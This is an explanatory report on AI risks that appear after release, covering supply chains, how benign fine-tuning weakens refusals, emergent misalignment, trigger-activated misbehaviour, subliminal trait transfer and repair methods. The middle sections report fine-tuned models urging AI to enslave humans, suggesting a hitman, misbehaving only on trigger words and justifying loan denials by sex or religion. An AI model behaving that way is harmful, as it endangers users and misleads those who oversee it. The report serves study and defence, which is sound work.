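# AI risks that appear late, after a model has left its original developer

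## How a model passes from its developer to its users, and what each party can see

A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trains on broad data so that other people can adapt it to many tasks. The best-known kind is the language model, which takes in text and produces more of it. Hospitals and banks rarely train their own models. They buy products from firms that took another developer's model, trained it further and built software around it. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) use the title term for the whole network of models, datasets and organisations behind such a product. They see the network's growth as a sign of a maturing industry, since firms that specialise can work more cheaply. But specialisation also means that usually no single organisation watches a model from beginning to end.

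A late-surfacing risk is one that people can first observe only after someone, often not the original developer, has adapted the model or put it to use. When the developer releases the model, the risk may not exist yet, or it may exist but not be visible. The developer can find out whether a newly trained model gives out dangerous instructions by asking it for them. But if another firm later trains the model on terse surgical records, and it then starts to leave drug allergies out of medical notes, the developer could not have found that fault at release because it did not exist yet.

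*Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that measuring a risk early in a system's life may give a different result from measuring it later, and that some risks are latent at first and grow as systems adapt. It adds that developers often have no information about how others may use their system, and that those who deploy it may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer did not see.

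### From training run to hospital ward

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a language model ends up in a hospital, where it turns a recorded consultation into a draft note for the doctor to sign.

The upstream developer, the organisation that trains and first releases the model, chooses the training data and method. It also gives the model safety training, meant to make it refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. At this stage the developer can inspect nearly everything that exists, including the data, the test results, and the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. It cannot observe how a hospital ward uses the model, because none is using it yet.

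At release, the developer chooses how much to hand over. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers and customers send requests over the network, usually through an API (application programming interface). With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop, compares the two. A hosted provider can monitor use and cut off a customer, although customers can still get round safeguards by clever prompting and sometimes by further training. After an open release, the developer has to rely on public forums and voluntary reports to learn of problems, and it cannot shut down the systems that others build.

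The model in this example has open weights. A medical-software firm downloads it and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, in this case several thousand clinical notes. The firm is called a downstream developer, and its version is called a derivative model. The firm controls the examples and can test the result for as long as it likes, but it often knows much less about the data used in earlier training. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The firm may also weaken the model's safety training without meaning to.

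Next, the firm or another company turns the model into a product. This integrator builds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model its instructions, connects it to a speech recogniser and lets it look things up in patient records. The product can also include parts from other suppliers. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes a diagnostic tool for lung X-rays whose maker bought the voice-recognition component from another company. The integrator decides what the model may read and do. Whether the integrator sees live consultations depends on its contract and on privacy law.

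The hospital is the deployer. It decides which clinics get the assistant and whether a doctor must check every note. It is also the first party in the chain to see real patients, real errors and their consequences, but it usually cannot see where an error came from. Hopkins and colleagues compare mixing AI components to blending a soup rather than assembling Lego bricks. Someone who has only the fine-tuned model cannot easily separate what the base model contributed from what the clinical notes contributed.

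If the firm had used hosted access, the provider could have replaced the model underneath the product. Hopkins and colleagues point out that such a change can break things downstream in ways the downstream firm may be unable to reverse. With open weights, the firm's copy doesn't change when the developer releases an update. This protects the hospital from surprises, but a corrected version won't reach patients until the firm has fine-tuned and tested it again.

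Partnership on AI notes that steps in a real chain can run in parallel, repeat or drop out, and that one company may fill several of these roles. According to Brown's paper, a hospital that spots a problem needs a way to report it back up the chain to whoever is best placed to fix it.

### Where late-surfacing risks come from

Risks that appear late have three sources. First, somebody may change the model by fine-tuning it, merging it with another, or compressing it to run on cheaper machines. The assistant that drops allergies because its training notes were terse is an example. Second, somebody may change the model's surroundings. The weights stay the same, but new software might give the model two patients' records at once, and it copies a line from the wrong one. Third, neither changes, but the hospital uses the assistant for longer, or on more kinds of people, than anyone tested. For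 example, the pilot clinics might have had no patients who spoke through an interpreter, while a clinic that joins in the second year has many. Engineers call this a distribution shift, which means the inputs in use differ from those in training or testing.

These causes can overlap, and a bad note does not show which of them produced it. An investigator can sometimes separate them by swapping parts, such as by running the original weights in the hospital's software on the same recording. If the new note includes the missing allergy, the fine-tuning is a more likely cause. But this test requires the original model, the software and the recording, which in the hospital case may be held by three different parties.

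In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty, which applies to technology in general. People can steer a technology early on, but at that stage they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives one reason for the early ignorance, which is that effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life.

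Released models fit the pattern of Collingridge's dilemma, which concerns how knowledge and control change over time. But in an AI supply chain, knowledge and control are also split between organisations at the same moment. The hospital learns about the missing allergies, while the people who could retrain the model work elsewhere and may never hear about the problem.

Collingridge thought some control was possible and proposed strategies for coping with his dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work, including these strategies. They include keeping several technical options open, so that nobody depends on a single technology, and favouring choices that people can still correct after a mistake. Neither form of release is obviously better by these standards. Hosted access lets the provider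 correct every customer's model at once, while open weights let the hospital's supplier keep an old version that works, or move to a different one, whatever the original developer decides.

### The chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues make the chain precise by treating it as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point, or node, is a component such as a dataset or a model. An arrow, or edge, runs from one component to another that depends on it. The nodes with arrows directly into a component are its parents, and every node from which some path of arrows leads to it is an ancestor. In the other direction it has children and descendants. One of their examples has four nodes, v0 to v3. With a fifth added for the hospital's product, and the labels changed to suit, it looks like this:

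```
v0 ──────► v1 ──────► v2 ──────► v4
                      ▲
                      │
                      v3

v0  web text            v1  base model
v2  clinical model      v3  clinical notes
v4  the hospital's assistant
```

The maker of a component usually knows its parents, sometimes its grandparents, and rarely the whole graph. The paper therefore assumes that the maker can see ancestors up to *m* hops (arrows) away, and the arrows between them. Interactions among ancestors more than *m* hops away are hidden interactions.

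Set *m* = 1 for the medical firm that makes v2, so that it knows about the base model and the clinical notes. Suppose there is also an arrow from v0 to v3, because whoever compiled the notes added text from the same websites that went into the base model. Some passages have then entered the firm's model through both the base model and the notes, and the model may be overconfident about whatever they cover. The firm does not see the extra arrow, so it has no reason to check for this.

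This definition only traces a component back to what went into it. Studying risks that appear late also requires tracing it forward, so this section adds a forward view that is not in the paper. Suppose the maker of a component can see its descendants up to *k* hops ahead. With *k* = 1, the developer of v1 knows that a medical firm has taken its model but not that a hospital relies on the result. With *k* = 2, the developer can also see the hospital's assistant. But no value of *k* reveals v3, the clinical notes that made the model drop allergies, because they are neither an ancestor nor a descendant of the base model. To follow what happens to its model, a developer would also have to see the other parents of each descendant.

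When a model's weights are open, *k* can be zero, because a firm can download the model without telling anyone. Counting hops also overstates what a developer can see, because the developer may know that v4 exists without ever seeing a consultation.

Arrows can also form loops. Suppose doctors file the notes the assistant drafts, and the medical firm buys those files for its next round of fine-tuning. An arrow then runs from v4 back to v3, and later versions learn from the output of earlier ones. Hopkins and colleagues warn that such loops can make text more uniform, and that hidden interactions make the loops more dangerous.

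One might hope that parties with short sight could make up for it by passing messages along the chain. Hopkins and colleagues tested this for one sort of message, a numerical explanation of which inputs drove a model's output. Each firm explains its own model and combines that with the explanation it got from upstream. For a straight chain of *d* models, and under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the expected squared error at the far end is at most

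C₃^(d−1) × E + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2)),

where E is the error in the explanation from the most upstream model and C₃ and C₄ are constants that depend partly on how noisily each firm estimates its own share. If C₃ were 2, a chain of four models would multiply the original error by 8 and add 7 × C₄. Simulations with small neural networks on artificial data pointed the same way: the combined explanation drifted further from the true one as the chain grew longer and as each model drew on more parents. A written warning that a model drops allergies need not decay at this rate, or at all. The result does suggest caution about any scheme in which each party knows the system only through its neighbour's account of it.

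### How much adaptation goes on

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the recorded links between parent and child models in a snapshot of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child. Most of these families span few generations. The paper's counts imply that about 41,000 of the children, roughly one in five, are at the end of two consecutive fine-tuning steps, and about 11,000 are at the end of three. Some models are nearly 40 generations deep.

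Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Only 18 were made directly from IBM's model. Five of these were fine-tunes, and 13 were quantizations, which are copies that store the weights less precisely so they can run on smaller machines. The other 128 all descended from two of the fine-tunes. A developer that could see only the direct derivatives of its model would have seen about 12% of the total.

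Information about a model is also often lost as developers adapt it. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative model's card, the page describing its uses and limits, is on average about half as long as the card of its parent, the model it was adapted from. Around 30% of derivative models have cards whose wording suggests they were generated automatically. Developers can attach conditions to use through a licence, but the licence changes in about 15% of recorded cases of one model being derived from another, mostly to looser terms and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence.

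Longpre and colleagues weighted their count of models by downloads, so that widely used models count for more. Annotators traced the origins of 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for 49.6% of all downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Models made by supervised fine-tuning (ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples) accounted for 21% of downloads, those made by continued pretraining (more of the original, general training) for 16%, and quantized copies for 4%. Together these make up about two-fifths of downloads. The paper reports that 7% of downloads were of models that had been through two or more rounds of adaptation, but its breakdown of the second round adds up to more than that, so the figure is best treated as rough.

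The same study found a growing layer of intermediaries that train no base models and mostly repackage models trained by others. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. A medical firm may well get its copy from one of them, and the original developer's download count would then not include it.

Neither study measures deployment. A downloaded model may end up in a product or only be tried briefly, and the annotated sample deliberately leaves out obscure models. Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that uploaders had recorded. A firm that fine-tunes a model privately and sells the result to hospitals leaves no such record, so the family tree would omit the clinical model and the assistant in the example above.

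## How further training after release changes a model's behaviour

The medical firm in the hospital example fine-tunes its model to write better clinical notes. Without the firm intending it, this training can also weaken the model's refusal to help forge prescriptions, because the model uses many of the same weights for both.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how further training affected the safety of Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. They trained the models on deliberately harmful data and, separately, on ordinary collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit,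 and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harm. Both models became less safe even after training on the harmless collections, though the harmful data made them worse.

The paper suggested two possible reasons. The models might have forgotten their safety training, or training for helpfulness might conflict with it. Experiments published in 2026 partly settle the question.

### Why refusals weaken

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network computes lists of numbers, called internal states, and passes them to the next layer. The last layer gives every possible next token a probability. Refusals tend to open with a few stock words such as "I can't", so whether the model refuses depends heavily on its internal state just before the answer begins.

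In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a model learns to represent harmful content during its original, general training, and that safety training mostly adds a route from those representations to a refusal. They call this route shallow because it depends on a few directions of change in the weights and on the last layers.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

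L = − Σ log p(answer | request)

Here p is the probability the model gives to an example's answer, and the sum runs over all the examples. If every example is a clinical note, L does not depend on how the model responds when someone asks how to rob a bank. So if an update happens to weaken the model's refusal to answer that question, nothing in the training restores it.

The same is true of every other ability the examples leave out, such as answering science questions. To find out why refusals suffer more, Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive each ability is to small changes in the weights. They took the gradient g of the log-probability of the right answer (a refusal, if the request is harmful) and averaged g gᵀ over 100 examples to get a matrix F. For a small change δ in the weights, the average squared change in that log-probability is about δᵀFδ. The largest eigenvalue of F therefore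 measures how much damage a small change in the worst direction can do.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold for refusals in one component of the last layer, but only about 1.2-fold for science questions. The effect on log-probability scales with the square root of the eigenvalue, so the same small change in the worst direction would now shift a refusal's log-probability about 3.3 times as much as before, and a science answer's about 1.1 times as much.

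Fine-tuning also made the models much less safe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 75.4% after training on 100 Alpaca examples. A version already trained on 10,000 extra safety examples went from 0% to 59.6%. The paper describes the loss of general ability as mild, which is generous for Llama, whose score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score fell by less than five points, while its rate of unsafe answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

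Guo and colleagues also copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. They take this as evidence that the last layer controls the switch, but that layer's state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the damage had happened. Copying states from earlier layers restored less of the preference. This result is more informative, because it means that the later layers of the fine-tuned model still shifted it towards compliance.

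A simpler test supports their account. When they forced the damaged models to begin each answer with an apology, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with less. An apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the models must have retained some of that information.

### The model still represents the request as harmful

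Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested whether harmful requests can still be told apart from harmless ones using a model's internal states after fine-tuning. For each of eight chat models, they trained a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of request from those internal states alone. They then applied the probes, without retraining them, to 138 versions of the models that they had fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

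They read the states at two places. One was the last token of the user's request, and the other was the last token before the model's answer, which belongs to the standard markers that hand the turn to the model. At each place they measured

d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / spread of the scores

and divided it by its value in the original model, so that 1 means no change.

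At the end of the request, the ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, it fell to a median of 0.38 in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 0.87 in the others. Most of this fall came from harmful requests moving towards the harmless side. The gap between the harmful and harmless means shrank to 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30, which together give a ratio of about 0.41 (0.53 / 1.30), close to the measured median.

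In one example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began to list the steps, though the probe still classed the request as harmful at its last token. When the model was instead given the same amount of training on school mathematics problems, it still refused.

These results are evidence against the idea that the models forget which requests are harmful. They do not show that a model uses the information the probe finds, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. The near-perfect scores are also partly due to the choice of test requests. On requests from other collections, the ratio at the end of the request fell to a median of 0.84 in the models with weakened refusals.

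Further training can damage a model's safety before the damage becomes obvious. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while they trained it on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. From the start, the weights moved steadily towards those of a comparison version trained on unsafe answers. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fastest part of this drift, then dropped below 1 after the drift slowed. Cao and colleagues found a similar delay. After 25 of 200 training steps, most of the internal change had happened, but harmful compliance had risen by less than half of its eventual increase. A firm that runs a safety check early in training could therefore get a reassuring result that no longer holds by the end.

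### How much depends on the data and the model

Cao and colleagues found that training on Alpaca with their main method weakened refusals in all 21 resulting versions, whereas training on mathematics and medical exam questions mostly did not. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds of data in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. They work for Lexsi Labs, which publishes the repair software described in the paper. The table gives the original models' average refusal rate on seven tests and the change in percentage points after fine-tuning.

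| Model | Original rate | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Further training on code made almost no difference to how often Qwen3-4B refused harmful requests, but it nearly eliminated refusals in Llama-3.2-3B. A downstream developer could not have predicted this difference from the subject of the training data. Measured refusal rates also depend on the test. The version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on medical data refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in one test and 22.1% in another.

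Fine-tuning can make a model less safe or slightly safer, depending on the model. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) made 235 versions of four models by fine-tuning them on harmless conversations, using popular methods that need little computing power. Llama's safety stayed comparatively stable, Qwen's improved slightly, and Gemma's declined the most. Mistral's safety varied most, but its developer had released it without specific safety training, so there was less safety to lose.

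### When narrow training has broad effects

Further training can also make a model worse in other ways while it still refuses harmful requests. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training set was code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

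But the fine-tuned model also changed in conversations unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this sense, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

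Betley and colleagues ran three comparisons to find the cause of the broad misalignment. They trained one model on secure code, another on the same insecure code but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching, and a third on examples of complying with harmful requests. None of them showed similar broad misalignment. The second comparison is the most informative, because the code was identical and only the reason for writing it had changed. They suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the examples imply, since secretly giving a user flawed code implies bad intent but giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not.

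Broad misalignment is different from a loss of refusals. The model trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while the model trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A firm that tests only for refusals could therefore approve a model that gives dangerous advice to people who asked for nothing harmful.

Ordinary conversation may not expose the problem either. Misaligned answers became more common when questions asked for a reply in the form of code, as in the training set, even in some models that had seemed unaffected. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word.

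Other teams have produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips instead of sabotaged code, with misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases. All of these datasets were still deliberately bad. In one experiment that Betley and colleagues discuss, training on mistakes that people had made naturally also led to broad misalignment, but the misalignment was closely associated with incoherent answers. It is still unclear how often an honest firm would trigger the effect by training on a carelessly prepared dataset.

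Training on a narrow set of harmful examples can also misalign models that accept images. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B, a small model of this kind, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then scored its answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for misalignment, keeping the worst of three attempts. The average score was 70.7 for questions with images and 41.2 for questions in text alone. The gap was wider in a version with a much smaller update to the weights, which averaged 39.1 with images and 1.2 with text alone, so a text-only test of that version would have found almost no misalignment.

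### Learning from other models, merging and compression

Developers often fine-tune a model on text that another model wrote, a form of distillation. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the numbers alone, though these included visible hints such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training data. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had little or no such effect.

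Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a trait can pass between models without such hints. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the same original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The trait did not carry over when the two models had different origins. Reading through a dataset may therefore not be enough for a downstream developer, who may also need to know which model wrote the data.

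Merging combines the weights of several models. Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that common merging methods can pass on unsafe behaviour from one of the original models. Even a merge meant to improve safety can reduce it. Seth and colleagues took a clinical assistant that had lost some of its refusals and added the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and its base. Adding the full difference cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the clinical score to 20.7%, both far lower than before the merge.

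Quantization, the most common form of compression, seems less dangerous. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, found that models quantized to 4 bits per weight stayed about as trustworthy as the originals. Pruning, which deletes weights, clearly reduced trustworthiness when it removed half of them. The quantization result is fairly reassuring about quantized copies like those of Granite, although an average can hide a failure on a particular kind of request.

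### An audit of public fine-tunes

Most of these experiments used models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. In November 2026, Han and Takahashi tested versions that other people had published on Hugging Face, in *Safety Direction Adapter*. Their main sample had 11 derivatives and three reference models, all from two families of small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They used 15 benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusals of harmless requests, and general ability.

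Safety fell by an average of 4.9 points out of 100 in the Llama group and rose by an average of 0.7 in the Qwen group. The table shows the individual changes, where a negative number means a worse score than the base model's.

| Derivative | Safety | Willingness to answer harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | +12.6 |
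| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | | |
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | −29.7 |

Each average depends heavily on one model. The Llama figure of 4.9 includes the raw base model, which had never been trained to follow instructions and scored 17.5 points lower on safety. The seven real derivatives lost 3.1 points on average, with a median of 2.0. In the Qwen group, Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained in safety, while the other three models lost 5.2 points on average. Qwen3-1.7B-FC also became far more likely to refuse harmless requests, so part of its gain may come from refusing more of everything. Vikhr-Instruct is a better example of a derivative that is safer than its base, because it gained 6.2 points with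 almost no increase in needless refusals.

The averages also can't be generalised to Hugging Face as a whole, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some that their makers had meant to be unsafe. Models this small may also have less safety to lose. The Llama reference model scored only 55.8 for safety before anyone modified it, and emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models. Two further groups of four larger derivatives had mixed results, with an average gain of 1.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and an average loss of 2.3 for Qwen3.5-27B.

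The scoring is also noisy. Three AI judges labelled each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them, so differences of a point or two between derivatives mean little. The audit does support the conclusion that derivatives of one base model can differ by 20 or 30 points, which makes the base model's safety score a poor guide to the safety of any particular derivative.

### Has this caused real harm?

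A lower test score does not show that a model has harmed anyone. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, March 2025) found that verified cases of real-world harm from modified models were scarce. Sceptics can add that many of the refusals a model loses matter little in practice, because few people will ask a note-taking assistant how to rob a bank, and those who do could look elsewhere.

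The clearest evidence since then comes from *Deepfakes on Demand*, in which Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to produce fake images of identifiable people. About 96% of the variants targeted women, and users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since late 2022. The number of downloads doesn't measure the number of victims, but people are modifying models on a large scale for a purpose that harms others.

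Those variants did what their makers intended. Accidental harm is harder to document because someone has to notice a bad output and then trace it to the fine-tuning, which is as difficult as it was with the missing allergies. A lack of confirmed cases could mean either that such harm is rare or that it is common but nobody has traced it.

In a case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to make an assistant for assessing credit risk. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to test fair lending, the share of answers that justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The test affected no real applicants, but someone denied a loan for such a reason would probably never find out.

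### What the downstream developer can do

Some of the damage is avoidable. LoRA, a common method that needs less computing power than ordinary fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. When Guo and colleagues used it on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 Alpaca examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of harmful requests, compared with 75.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure was 44.8%, so the method delays the problem more than it prevents it. The original developer can also try to make a model more resistant to such changes before release.

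A model that further training has made unsafe can be repaired with few examples. Guo and colleagues brought unsafe answers back to 0% with 10 safety examples after the smaller training run, and with 50 after the larger one. The models mostly kept their general ability, although one version lost 10.6 points on a reading test. A 0% rate of unsafe answers does not show whether the model now refuses harmless requests too, so a firm would have to test for that separately.

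Someone who has only the finished model can patch its weights. Han and Takahashi calculated a correction once from the safety-trained base model and added it to every derivative in the family. They compared this method with two earlier ones on the Llama group. The table shows the average change in points, and negative numbers again mean a worse score.

| Repair | Safety | Willingness to answer harmless requests | General ability |
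|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |

RESTA and SafetyLock look equally good on safety alone, but SafetyLock made the models much less useful. Han and Takahashi's own patch also lowered the overall score of three of the derivatives, and it lowered the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models' willingness to answer harmless requests by 7.6 points. They calculated the patch from different prompts in the same benchmarks they used to test it, so it may work less well on unfamiliar requests.

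Fine-tuning a clinical assistant on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors cut its refusal rate on one test from 87.0% to 57.5%. Of the repairs Seth and colleagues tried, SafeMerge, which blends in safer weights layer by layer, worked best. It took 4.3 seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72.0%, recovering about half of the loss without reducing clinical accuracy.

Emergent misalignment is also hard to remove completely. Gulati and Raval tried further training on good examples and adjusting the model's internal states while it ran. Both helped a lot, but some of the harmful behaviour remained.

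A firm can also monitor requests without changing the model. Because the internal states at the end of a request change so little, Cao and colleagues suggest that a monitor built for the original model will keep working after harmless fine-tuning. It would catch openly harmful requests, but the loan assistant gave its worst answers to questions about loans. Seth and colleagues also repaired that assistant. It then refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, more than before fine-tuning, but still justified decisions by sex, religion and similar characteristics in 83.3% of its answers to the fair-lending prompts.

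## How tools, memory and surrounding software change what a model does

The medical firm in the hospital example could change how the assistant behaves without changing the model's weights, by changing the scaffold, which is the software around the model. For example, it could reword the instructions that go with each recording, let the assistant search patient records, or have it write five drafts and keep the best one.

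### More capability from the same weights

The simplest change is to the prompt, the text the model receives. A firm can add a few solved examples to it, or ask the model to work through a problem step by step. Tools need more software. The model writes a request, such as a database search, and the scaffold, the software around the model, runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. An agent is a system that repeats this cycle many times, with the model choosing the next step after each result. Its scaffold may also store notes or hand parts of the task to other copies of the model.

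A scaffold can also request many answers and choose among them. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in 20, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, software that runs it repeatedly raises the chance of at least one correct answer to 64% with 20 attempts and 99.4% with 100. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The software also has to identify the correct answer among the attempts. A programmer can run each candidate program against a set of tests, but a hospital has no such test for a clinical note.

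In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for comparing such methods, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, they take a model trained with C arithmetic operations and look up its test scores with and without the method. They then estimate C′, the number of training operations a model of the same family would need to reach the higher score without the method. The gain is C′ / C.

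Suppose a developer trained a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and a new way of prompting raises its score on a mathematics test from 40% to 55%. If an unaided model would need 2 × 10²⁵ operations to score 55%, the gain is

(2 × 10²⁵) / (4 × 10²⁴) = 5

On that test, the model now performs like one trained with five times as much compute. Its training compute is still 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, so laws that set duties by training compute apply to it as before.

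Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5. The table shows four of them. The first three need no further training, and the fourth needs a separately trained checker.

| Method | Test | Gain | Cost per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | over 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Many | over 9 | 10 times |
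| An agent scaffold called LATS | HumanEval (programming) | over 10 | about 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | A mathematics test | over 26 | 200 times |

These are rough lower bounds that Davidson and colleagues calculated from other researchers' results. Solved examples produced smaller gains on other tests, so a gain of 26 on one test does not make a model 26 times better trained in general. Nobody knew how the gains combine, so it would be wrong to multiply 9 by 10 and conclude that an agent that reasons step by step has a gain of 90.

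For risks that appear late, the cost of these improvements matters more than their exact size. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4. Teaching a model to use a web browser cost about 0.01% as much as its original training, which for GPT-4 would be about $5,000. Many organisations that could not pay to train such a model could pay to improve one. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which developers start protective measures while the unimproved model is still below a dangerous level of capability.

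Developers have since trained models to reason step by step, so the 2023 figures describe an earlier generation. But the scaffold still makes a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 tests players on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores them on how few actions they need compared with people. According to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models.

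ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail on the previous version, which ran at six levels of reasoning effort in each setup.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning mostly helped in the standard setup and made almost no difference in the adapted one. The adapted setup was also cheaper at every level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, it cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard setup.

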